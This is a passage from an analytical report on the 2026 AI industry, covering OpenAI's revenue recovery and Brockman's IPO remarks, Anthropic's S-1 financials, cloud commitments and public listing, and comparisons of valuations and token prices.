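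Google has been weakest in agents, the fastest-growing type of use. "Cached" tokens, which agents reread and suppliers charge less for, make up a share of Google's token usage less than half that of its rivals, according to a note that Ramp published on 2 November. Google's position may be improving. In early December, after it launched Gemini 4 Neon, it took 51.5% of the combined spending on Google and Anthropic models at OpenRouter, up more than ten percentage points in a week, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). OpenAI's lead over Anthropic there in September began in much the same way and is weak evidence about large enterprises.

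Amazon sells both companies' models and has invested in both, so it can profit whichever one its customers choose. In Menlo's survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models together accounted for about 99% of spending, leaving about 1% for Amazon's own models and all others.

SpaceX's AI business, the former xAI, is growing faster on Ramp. The share of firms that paid it rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. Kharazian expects it to become a third major competitor and push prices down further. It started with programmers, as Anthropic did, but still has only about a seventh as many customers on Ramp.

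### Open-weight models and falling prices

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies compete to offer the same model at a low price. Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Large US companies use open-weight models much less. Menlo estimates that these models make up 19% of enterprise use and 4% of spending.

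Price accounts for the difference between those two shares. In Menlo's data, open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed models $0.70. For every 100 million tokens, the 19 million that go to open-weight models cost $2.47, or 4% of the bill, and the 81 million that go to closed models cost $56.70. If companies moved another 19 million of those tokens to open-weight models, the total bill would fall by 18%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the other closed suppliers would together lose nearly a quarter of their revenue from this work.

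Chinese developers receive 89% of what US enterprises spend on open-weight models, with 61% going to Moonshot AI's Kimi alone. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, which has built on a Chinese open-weight model. Dresser had named Cursor as an OpenAI customer in April. A software company like Cursor can spend heavily on OpenAI's models and still replace some of them with its own. So far, only 10% of AI developers in Menlo's survey train existing models further for their own purposes, and nearly all of those need outside help.

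For now, competition has reduced the leading companies' prices more than their market shares. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at a price 20% below the previous version's. At OpenRouter, paid token use grew 52-fold between early January and late November, but spending grew only 8.4-fold because the average price fell by 84%. Spending there stopped keeping pace with use in early October. On Ramp, the average price of a token fell by 21% in a month, and total AI spending rose by only 1.65% in October. At such prices, OpenAI and Anthropic can sell far more tokens without earning much more.

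## July to 4 November 2026: OpenAI's sales recover and Brockman speaks

OpenAI cut its prices in the summer of 2026 and still had its best quarter so far. It told investors on 10 November that revenue had reached $10 billion in July to September, up from $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Revenue grew 49%, compared with 18% the quarter before. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% over the same three months, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI was no longer growing more slowly than Anthropic, but Anthropic's lead in quarterly revenue widened from $4.9 billion to about $7 billion.

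The losses grew too, but more slowly than revenue. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarizes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the investor documents. Combined with the loss reported in August, its figures give this comparison:

| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss, without share-based pay | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
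| Share-based pay | $2.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Operating loss including share-based pay | $12.3 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by 24%, or $4.1 billion, to $20.9 billion, while its revenue rose by 49%, or $3.3 billion. If both kept growing at those rates, revenue would catch up with costs after about four more quarters, in the autumn of 2027. By then OpenAI would have to take in about $50 billion a quarter, as much as it would take in over a whole year at its September rate.

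### What lifted sales

OpenAI told investors in August that growth had picked up since it released a series of new models in July, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026). *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026), from the Chinese business daily Yicai (第一财经), credits GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks. 新浪财经's *OpenAI第三季度营收升至100亿美元* (2026) also credits the later Astra model and OpenAI's image models, which customers bought through the API.

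API customers can adopt a new model within weeks, so the July releases could plausibly have caused the growth that began that month. Astra can explain only the growth at the end of the quarter. Dali Rajic, whom OpenAI hired in August to lead sales, arrived too late to have started the recovery.

Lower prices also helped. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, lists "aggressive price cuts" alongside new models and AI agents. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI cut the price of its two newest models while businesses were watching their AI bills and moving some work to cheap Chinese systems. The *Journal* cited outside data showing that some businesses chose OpenAI because they wanted a cheaper alternative to Claude.

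The average price of tokens fell by 35% between late June and early November, to about $0.59 per million, according to 金融界. At the lower price, a customer has to use 54% more tokens to keep its bill the same (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54), and about three times as many to double it. OpenAI's own prices may have moved differently, and some of its business customers pay fixed fees, but its enterprise growth must have involved a very large increase in use.

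Consumer sales also contributed. ChatGPT had close to 100 million paying users by the end of the quarter, 金融界 reports, compared with about 50 million in March. They made up 8.5% of weekly users, slightly more than in the previous quarter. Advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February, reached a run rate of $1 billion in August, only about 2.5% of the company's total at the time.

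These causes are hard to separate. Customers who switched from Claude to GPT-5.6 Sol may have preferred the model, its price or both, and Anthropic had made switching easier by releasing an expensive model that disappointed some developers. How much of the shift came from price matters for an IPO because a competitor can match a price cut in a day.

### Codex and the single app

OpenAI's most direct competitor to Claude Code was its own coding agent, Codex, which also edits and tests a program's files and leaves the result for a programmer to review. Individuals and small firms get Codex with a ChatGPT Plus, Pro or Business subscription, which has a fixed fee and a usage limit. OpenAI has also been seeking contracts with large companies, and developers who build on its models through the API pay by the token. Codex therefore brings in both fixed and consumption-based revenue.

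From 31 December, subscribers' use of ChatGPT and Codex will draw on one shared allowance, according to 金融界, although conversations with ChatGPT's Instant model will not count toward it. If a plan allowed 100 units of use a week, a subscriber who used 80 on Codex would have 20 left for ChatGPT's other models. The tighter limits protect OpenAI from subscribers who run an agent all day for a flat fee, and give those subscribers a reason to buy a more expensive plan.

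Codex grew from 3 million weekly users in early April to 20 million in August, by OpenAI's count, doubling about every seven weeks. Weekly users don't necessarily pay, though. By August OpenAI had also launched the "superapp" it had planned in the spring, which combines Codex, ChatGPT and web browsing, so some of the new users may have been ChatGPT users who tried Codex because it was now in the same app.

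Brockman had explained the plan for the app in April, in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He wanted OpenAI to concentrate on AI that uses a person's computer to help with work and other tasks. He argued that the company's text models were good enough to justify the bet, saying that the debate over their limits was settled and "it is going to go to AGI". By July he was describing a further step, in which the app's interface would gradually disappear and leave a persistent agent that acts for its user, according to Kantrowitz (2026), in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

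The technical reason for joining the two products is that writing code is useful for much more than making software. If an accountant asks which invoices two systems record differently, an agent can write and run a short program that lists the mismatches. The accountant does not need to see the code or know that Codex was involved. ChatGPT alone might only explain how to do the comparison.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, about 50 times as many as Codex. If one in 20 of them began to hand tasks to an agent, that would be about 50 million people. As with Simo's plan in March for heavier use of ChatGPT, OpenAI would profit only if these users or their employers paid more, which is why the shared limit matters.

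### Friar's August briefing

Friar was the first to claim that OpenAI earned more from businesses than from consumers, almost three months before Brockman did. She told shareholders this on 14 August, according to a person at the meeting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. "We entered the year at 60-40," she said, with consumers supplying the 60. OpenAI had forecast that the two would be equal at the end of 2026.

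She put the company's run rate at $40 billion, about twice the level of a year earlier. July's revenue was 20% higher than June's, and "business customers" were up 32%. If the 32% refers to revenue from business customers, and they supplied 45% of June's total, other revenue grew by about 10% in the month. If it refers to the number of customers, it is a poor guide to revenue, because a few heavy users account for most of the spending.

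Friar also said businesses had moved on from "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff run up large AI bills without showing results, and now focused on the "cost per unit of intelligence". As evidence that OpenAI could compete on that basis, she cited its price cuts and said its newest model was 54% more efficient at coding tasks done by agents.

Greater efficiency attracts customers but reduces OpenAI's revenue per task. If "54% more efficient" means the model needs 54% fewer tokens, a task that used to cost $10 costs $4.60 at the same price per token, and customers have to run more than twice as many tasks before OpenAI's revenue rises. If it means 54% more work per token, the same task costs about $6.50. Either way, OpenAI was relying on customers to give its agents much more work.

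Brockman, who also spoke at the meeting, was asked about Chinese open-source models and said it was a misunderstanding that open source is cheaper. But businesses surveyed by Menlo paid less than a fifth as much per token for open-weight models as for closed ones. He could still be right about some tasks, if a cheap model needs many more tokens or a lot of an engineer's time to finish them.

Shareholders learned nothing about an IPO date. The executives said they could not discuss timing because of the confidential filing.

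### Brockman's wider job

Brockman helped found OpenAI in 2015 and is its president. For much of the company's history, that role did not include running sales or the main products, but it expanded in 2026. He took over the product organization when Simo went on leave in April and became more involved in running the business side during the summer, according to the *Journal*'s account in CBINEWS. Kitson notes that his responsibilities now formally include product development.

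Dina reports that Brockman helped present OpenAI's results on the investor call of 10 November, with Friar and Thibault Sottiaux, a product leader. He therefore knew the third-quarter figures well, but he also had an interest in how people saw them, because the recovery largely reflected how well the products he ran were doing. Friar is mainly responsible for the accounts, the audit and the draft S-1.

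### The exchange in Napa

On 4 November, an interviewer at the *Wall Street Journal*'s technology conference in Napa asked Brockman whether OpenAI would be ready for an IPO in 2027. "I think so," he replied, according to a Reuters report translated by 凤凰网. He also said he felt very confident about the state of the business after a year of great progress.

24matins' *OpenAI prépare déjà son avenir à Wall Street* (2026), a French report, gives the fullest account of his other remarks. Brockman said most of OpenAI's revenue now came from the enterprise market, which had once supplied only about 30%. He added that consumer revenue was still growing, so the change did not come from a decline in ChatGPT. He cited a recent partnership with the bank JPMorgan Chase as an example of the company's progress with large customers.

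*OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) quotes Brockman calling the first and second quarters "pretty rough". In the third quarter, the run rate rose by 70%, mainly because the enterprise business doubled. Brockman attributed this to long investment rather than a few lucky weeks.

Brockman was unusually frank about Anthropic for an executive preparing an IPO. He acknowledged that while Anthropic was gaining ground with Claude Code, hardly anyone was talking about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. He said OpenAI had kept working quietly and had caught up. He also recalled that a year earlier many companies had doubted whether OpenAI was serious about business customers. OpenAI had learned, he said, that it needed to help them choose the most important steps, earn their trust and show that it would be a reliable partner for years.

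Reports of the event mix these remarks with background that the reporters added:

| Statement | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will be ready for an IPO in 2027 | Brockman, answering a question |
| Most revenue comes from businesses | Brockman |
| The first half of 2026 was hard | Brockman |
| Run rate rose 70% in the third quarter and enterprise doubled | Brockman |
| OpenAI had been behind Claude Code | Brockman |
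| GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work turned sales around | 第一财经's reporter |
| Anthropic might list before the end of the year | Reuters' background |
| OpenAI was raising about $30 billion privately | Earlier Reuters reporting |

The summary line of 凤凰网's article attributes the forecast about Anthropic's listing to Brockman, but the article itself gives it as background. It would have been odd for OpenAI's president to announce a competitor's timetable. Kitson's headline reports that OpenAI "expects to be ready", which makes "I think so" sound like a company forecast.

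Brockman was probably right that the recovery was more than luck, because revenue for the whole quarter had risen by nearly half. Circumstances may also have helped, since businesses had begun looking for something cheaper than Claude at about the time OpenAI cut its prices. His figures stopped at the end of September, five weeks before he spoke, so they could not show whether growth had continued in October.

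### Testing the majority claim

If OpenAI's run rate rose by 70% in the third quarter and ended at $50 billion, it started at $50 billion ÷ 1.7, or about $29.4 billion. An enterprise business that doubles within a company growing by 70% increases its share of revenue by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.7, or about 1.18. To supply half of the run rate at the end of September, it needed only 42.5% at the start of July:

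| Enterprise share, start of July | Enterprise share, end of September | Growth in all other revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 57% |
| 40% | 47% | 50% |
| 42.5% | 50% | 48% |
| 45% | 53% | 45% |
| 50% | 59% | 40% |

The evidence for all three figures in this calculation is good. Dina reports that OpenAI told investors it ended September with a run rate of about $50 billion. The company also told Forlini that its enterprise run rate doubled in the quarter, so the total and the doubling are both measured as run rates.

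Blake describes the 70% as an annualized growth rate, which would mean growth of only about 14% in the quarter, while 24matins describes it as growth in the run rate during the quarter. OpenAI's recognized revenue shows that 24matins is right. If monthly revenue rose steadily from $2.45 billion to $4.17 billion (run rates of $29.4 billion and $50 billion), it would total about $9.7 billion to $9.9 billion over the three months, close to the $10 billion OpenAI reported. Friar's August figures, which implied a run rate of about $30 billion at the start of July, also fit.

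Enterprise's share of revenue at the start of July is less certain. In early June, Dresser still put it at 40%, and a doubling of enterprise revenue would have raised that only to 47%. But Friar said in August that enterprise revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue, which fits the growth rates on her slides only if enterprise began July with at least 45%. Its share may have risen in June, or Dresser may have used a rounded or slightly old figure. Blake writes that the two businesses were already roughly equal early in 2026, which contradicts both Dresser and Friar.

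If enterprise's starting share was 45%, it supplied about 53% of the run rate at the end of September, and Brockman's claim is true by a small margin. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the split after the investor call as roughly half and half. Kitson's phrase "the bulk" suggests a much larger majority than any of these figures support. The figures are consistent with one another, but they all come from OpenAI, and no outside organization can see both its business and its consumer sales.

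Brockman's word "now" in November refers to the current share of revenue, which may differ from the share for the full year. If enterprise revenue rose steadily from 45% to 53% of the total during the quarter, it made up about half of the revenue OpenAI recognized in those three months. Assuming a share of 40% to 45% in the first half, businesses supplied only about 45% of revenue for the first nine months of the year. A prospectus with full-year accounts for 2026 could therefore show a consumer majority or an even split, even if Brockman's statement was true.

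By the same calculation, if enterprise revenue doubled from 45% of the total, all other revenue still had to grow by about 45% in three months, from $16.2 billion a year to $23.5 billion. This supports Brockman's remark that consumer revenue was growing, but the rise is surprisingly large. The proportion of ChatGPT users who pay was only slightly higher than in the second quarter, and advertising revenue had reached just $1 billion. The remaining growth would have to come from more users overall or from subscribers moving to expensive plans. Codex may have encouraged subscribers to upgrade, in which case a product for professionals also increased OpenAI's consumer revenue.

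OpenAI has not published a definition of enterprise revenue, and a majority this small could depend on the definition. Advertisers, for example, are businesses, but they pay OpenAI to show advertisements to consumers. Counting $1 billion of advertising as enterprise rather than consumer revenue would raise the enterprise share by two percentage points, enough to turn 49% into 51%.

Based on the April estimate, OpenAI's run rate would be about $8 billion higher if it counted Azure sales gross, as Anthropic does with its own cloud sales. Nearly all of that increase would come from businesses, bringing enterprise to about $34.5 billion of $58 billion, or 59%. Brockman's claim is therefore better supported when measured by customer spending on OpenAI's models than by the revenue OpenAI books.

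Even if OpenAI got 59% of its revenue from businesses, it would still rely on them less than Anthropic, which gets about 80% of its revenue from them. At the end of September, OpenAI's consumer business still had a run rate of more than $20 billion, which might reassure investors who worry that companies will cut their AI budgets. Brockman was more interested in showing that OpenAI no longer depended on its consumer business.

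### What "I think so" commits OpenAI to

Brockman gave an opinion about OpenAI's preparation and did not say that it would list in 2027. If the year ends without an IPO, he can still say that the company was ready and chose to wait. Friar had gone further in August, when she privately told employees that OpenAI "will be" public in 2027. Brockman had a reason to choose weaker words, since he was speaking in public while the SEC was reviewing the company's draft.

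He named no month or quarter, so his answer was also consistent with what executives had told shareholders in August, that they could not discuss timing.

Brockman also said nothing in Napa about price, and he did not withdraw Altman's June condition that OpenAI would not go public at less than $1 trillion. Investors in the private funding round then under way were considering a higher valuation, but they were large backers, many of whom already owned shares. Kitson reports that OpenAI wanted the money partly in case the 2027 listing slipped, although Brockman expressed confidence that the company would be ready.

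Brockman also did not promise a public S-1 by any particular date. Even with the required 15 days between the public filing and the roadshow, OpenAI could keep its accounts confidential until early December 2027 and still list by the end of that year.

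## October to December 2026: Anthropic's prospectus and listing

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and listed on 19 November, while OpenAI's draft stayed confidential. Investors now have Anthropic's detailed accounts and will judge OpenAI's shares against them. Anthropic took about 24 weeks to go from its confidential submission to its first trade, longer than the usual 11 to 17.

The October filing covered results only to the end of June. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, wrote that Wall Street might want to see third-quarter numbers before the shares began trading. Anthropic added them a week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

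### Revenue and costs

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. About $13.1 billion of that, or 80%, came from consumption-based fees, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kahn attributes all of these fees to enterprise customers, but some probably come from individuals, such as hobbyists who pay for extra use beyond a plan's limit. Businesses also contribute to subscription revenue when they buy fixed-price Claude seats for their staff. The business share of revenue could therefore be higher or lower than 80%, which makes that figure a loose comparison for Brockman's claim that businesses supply most of OpenAI's revenue.

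Subscriptions were growing faster than usage fees by the summer. Sacra puts subscription revenue at $6.9 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $3.8 billion for the third quarter, more than in the entire first half.

Anthropic's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, was $2.4 billion in the first half, up 135% from a year earlier. Sales grew much faster, so this cost fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents, which would give Anthropic a gross margin of about 85%. Anthropic books the fees it pays to cloud partners as a marketing expense, which makes the margin higher than it would be under other accounting.

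Developing new models cost much more than running the existing ones. Kahn reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research and development, but that figure is probably the whole research budget, including salaries, because Sacra, citing the amended filing, puts Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure expense for the half-year at $8.9 billion. If cost of revenue is almost entirely computing, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on computing for research and other purposes, still more than two and a half times what it spent on computing to serve customers.

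Sacra's figures also make it possible to work out each quarter's results:

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Increase on the previous quarter | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
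| Operating result | loss of $1.67 billion | profit of $0.97 billion | loss of $0.57 billion |

### The third quarter

In mid-October, the press reported that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The amended filing gives higher figures of $16.956 billion and 15%. The October filing had already disclosed the revenue indirectly, as 86 times the figure for the last quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used that multiple in *Anthropic, First Read* to calculate revenue of about $16.9 billion, and pointed out that this was the first quarter in which Anthropic's revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before.

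Growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Lower prices account for little of this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimates price cuts and contract discounts cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mainly blames the models. He says users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable's data-retention rules put some customers off, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the summer, and expects growth to have picked up in the fourth quarter. His explanation fits spending data from Ramp and OpenRouter, which showed OpenAI gaining on Anthropic until September.

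*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic gives two costs as the main reasons for its return to an operating loss. It spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

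The adjusted margin also excludes share-based pay. On that measure, Anthropic earned about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second. OpenAI, whose adjusted result also excludes share-based pay, lost $10.9 billion in the same quarter on much lower revenue. The two companies' other adjustments may differ, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of more than $13 billion.

### The loss of more than $80 billion

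Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, five times its revenue. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) presented this as a sign of how much the company was spending. It was not. Operating expenses for the half-year came to about $17 billion, and nearly all of the loss came from changes in the estimated value of financing:

| | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
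|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Changes in the value of notes and similar financing | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion | $94.3 billion |
| Other items, including any taxes | $7.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion | $104.0 billion |

(Columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Much of this financing took the form of convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The more a company's shares rise, the larger the loss it has to record on these notes. Suppose an investor lends $10 billion and can exchange the note for 100 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the shares rise to $250, the note is worth $25 billion. The company then has to add $15 billion to its liabilities and record a loss of the same size, although it has paid nothing.

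Anthropic's investors record the opposite entry. Before the S-1 came out, Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon had once reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock.

These charges reflect a real cost to Anthropic's shareholders, though they do not mean that the company was running out of money. In the example, the investor gets shares worth $25 billion for $10 billion, leaving the other owners with a smaller part of a more valuable company. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's notes as effectively converted already. If he is right, such charges should largely disappear from later accounts.

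Cash flow gives a better idea of how the business was doing. Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. Cash flow can be positive despite an operating loss because share-based pay and the donation charges count as expenses but use no cash.

### Sales through cloud partners

The S-1 confirms that Anthropic reports sales through cloud platforms gross, before subtracting what it pays the platforms. This affects a large share of its revenue, according to the draft prospectus that Reuters obtained in September. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, puts sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion in 2025. That was 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two platforms about $351 million,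 or 16 cents for every dollar of those sales.

Net counting would therefore have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by 7.7%. This supports the unnamed source who told Axios that the difference was 6% to 10%, and is hard to reconcile with Dresser's claim in April that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was about $8 billion too high. Even if all of that run rate had come through cloud platforms, fees of 16% would have amounted to only $4.9 billion. Reuters' calculation leaves out Microsoft, and the fees might have risen in 2026, but they would have had to rise a great deal for Dresser to be right. Lowering Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by the same 7.7% leaves about $15.7 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

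Anthropic's dependence on these partners is a bigger concern than the accounting. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it computers, sell its models and compete with it. At the end of 2025, they were collecting 60% of the $909 million that Anthropic's customers owed. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that cloud providers can see its prices and terms, which could influence how they allocate computing capacity and which models they promote.

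### Customers who can leave

Anthropic relied less on its largest customers in 2026 than in 2025. Two customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025, but none supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The top five together supplied about a quarter of revenue in those nine months. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half.

Most revenue still comes from a small group of customers. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 250 had spent more than $10 million. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of about $230 a year, close to the annual price of a $20 monthly subscription.

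Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who had left or cut back. PitchBook (2026), writing before the public filing, had conservatively estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. It also argued that Anthropic's customers stay because of contracts, while consumers stay out of habit. The S-1 contradicts this, because many of the contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

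Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, has already shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Anthropic may also have to turn customers away. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms.

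### Commitments that Anthropic cannot easily leave

Anthropic buys computing on much stricter terms than it sells it. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the October filing, including $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Chip leases brought the total to as much as $750 billion, much of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

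In the November amendment, the company gave its own total for the first time, $895.4 billion. This includes short-term commitments and leases that have not yet begun, so most of the difference from Kahn's count probably comes from a broader definition and not from a week of new deals. Anthropic did raise its commitment to Google's cloud in that week's filing, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The payments fall due over almost two decades:

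| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, which was $67.8 billion, and about 77% more than its annual spending on computing at that pace. Over the following three years, the payments average $116 billion a year. If Anthropic kept earning $1.72 in revenue per dollar spent on computing, as it did in the third quarter, that spending would correspond to about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times the third-quarter pace. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline over time.

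Fixed costs make a fall in demand much more damaging. Suppose a company has $100 of revenue, $58 of computing costs and $27 of other costs, leaving a profit of $15. These were roughly Anthropic's proportions in the third quarter, before share-based pay and donations. If customers cut their use by 20%, revenue falls to $80. A company that could reduce its computing costs in proportion would still make almost $7, but one that had to pay the full $58 would lose $5.

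Anthropic wants to reduce this risk by persuading businesses to sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. A customer that promises to spend $10 million a year gets a lower price per token but must pay the $10 million even if it uses less. Anthropic gives up some revenue per token to make its income more predictable.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of revenue still to come from these contracts, which was only about 1.5% of its commitments and less than two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter pace. That total had grown by 28% since June, more slowly than revenue, so the company was becoming more dependent on customers without such contracts.

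At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. That is enough to cover the first year of commitments about twice, even without any sales. Some commitments may also be easier to end than the total suggests. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the SpaceX contracts have a 90-day notice period, though Anthropic could lose the capacity if SpaceX can also use that clause.

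Anthropic could avoid most of these obligations by renting only the capacity it needs each month, but its third-quarter loss shows how expensive that can be. The company plans to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity, including dedicated data centers. This should raise its profit margin as long as customers keep buying, but would deepen its losses if they stopped.

### The sale

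Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough for it to raise both numbers, and on 18 November it sold 980 million shares at $83, according to Anthropic (2026). News reports gave several totals for the money raised, because the company also sold extra shares to the underwriters and a separate block to business partners:

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount at $83 |
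|---|---|---|
| Initial offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares bought by the underwriters | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to chip and cloud companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) uses the $81.3 billion figure, already more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June on the same basis. Anthropic (2026) gives $93.5 billion for the completed IPO, of which existing shareholders received almost $2 billion. The number of shares they sold is divisible by seven, so the sellers appear to have been the seven founders, each of whom had planned to sell about $250 million of stock.

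Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before fees, almost as much as OpenAI raised in its record $122 billion private round in March. Like OpenAI, it raised part of the money from its suppliers. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of nonvoting shares sold privately. These companies profit from Anthropic's spending, so the $83 a share they paid is weaker evidence of the shares' value than ordinary investors' orders.

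### The first two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US stock indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If Anthropic had sold its IPO shares at that price, it would have received about $15 billion more.

Reports of what the company was worth that week differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. The usual figure of $1.5 trillion at the offer price is a fully diluted valuation, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). It includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, and implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower value for a higher share price, which implies only about 13.4 billion shares. The smaller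 count presumably leaves out most of those future shares. The last column of this table uses the fully diluted count throughout:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offer | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83 | | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first close | about $97 | +17% | $1.8 trillion |
| Following week, lowest trade | $73.85 | −11% | $1.3 trillion |
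| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | $1.9 trillion |
| Early December, close | $119.68 | +44% | $2.2 trillion |

Before the listing, the investor Ken Fisher warned that buyers often get a better price if they wait (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). Waiting did offer a better price for a few days, as technology stocks fell and Anthropic's shares traded below the offer price within a week of listing. The shares then rose 15.9% on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026) and reached $123.18 on 3 December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

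Swings of this size make any single day's price a poor measure of Anthropic's value. The shares sold in the IPO were only about 6% of the fully diluted total, so fairly few buyers and sellers could move the price of the whole company. Expected demand from index funds may also have pushed the price up. Nasdaq changed its rules in May so that very large new companies can join the Nasdaq-100 index quickly, and funds that track the index then have to buy their shares. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, suggests that Anthropic's coming entry into the index could lift the shares further.

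### Comparing the two valuations

At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue ($1.5 trillion ÷ $67.8 billion). OpenAI was reportedly raising $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its end-of-September revenue run rate of $50 billion. On these figures, OpenAI looks only slightly more expensive relative to revenue.

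The two ratios use different measures of revenue, however. Anthropic's uses recognized revenue, and OpenAI's uses a run rate. OpenAI recognized $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion annualized, and on that basis its ratio is 31. The companies' different methods of counting cloud sales need a correction too. The table uses Anthropic's 2025 fees and the April estimate that gross counting would add $8 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue:

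| Valuation divided by | Anthropic at $83 | OpenAI at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue times four, each company's own method | 22 | 31 |
| The same, both net | 24 | 31 |
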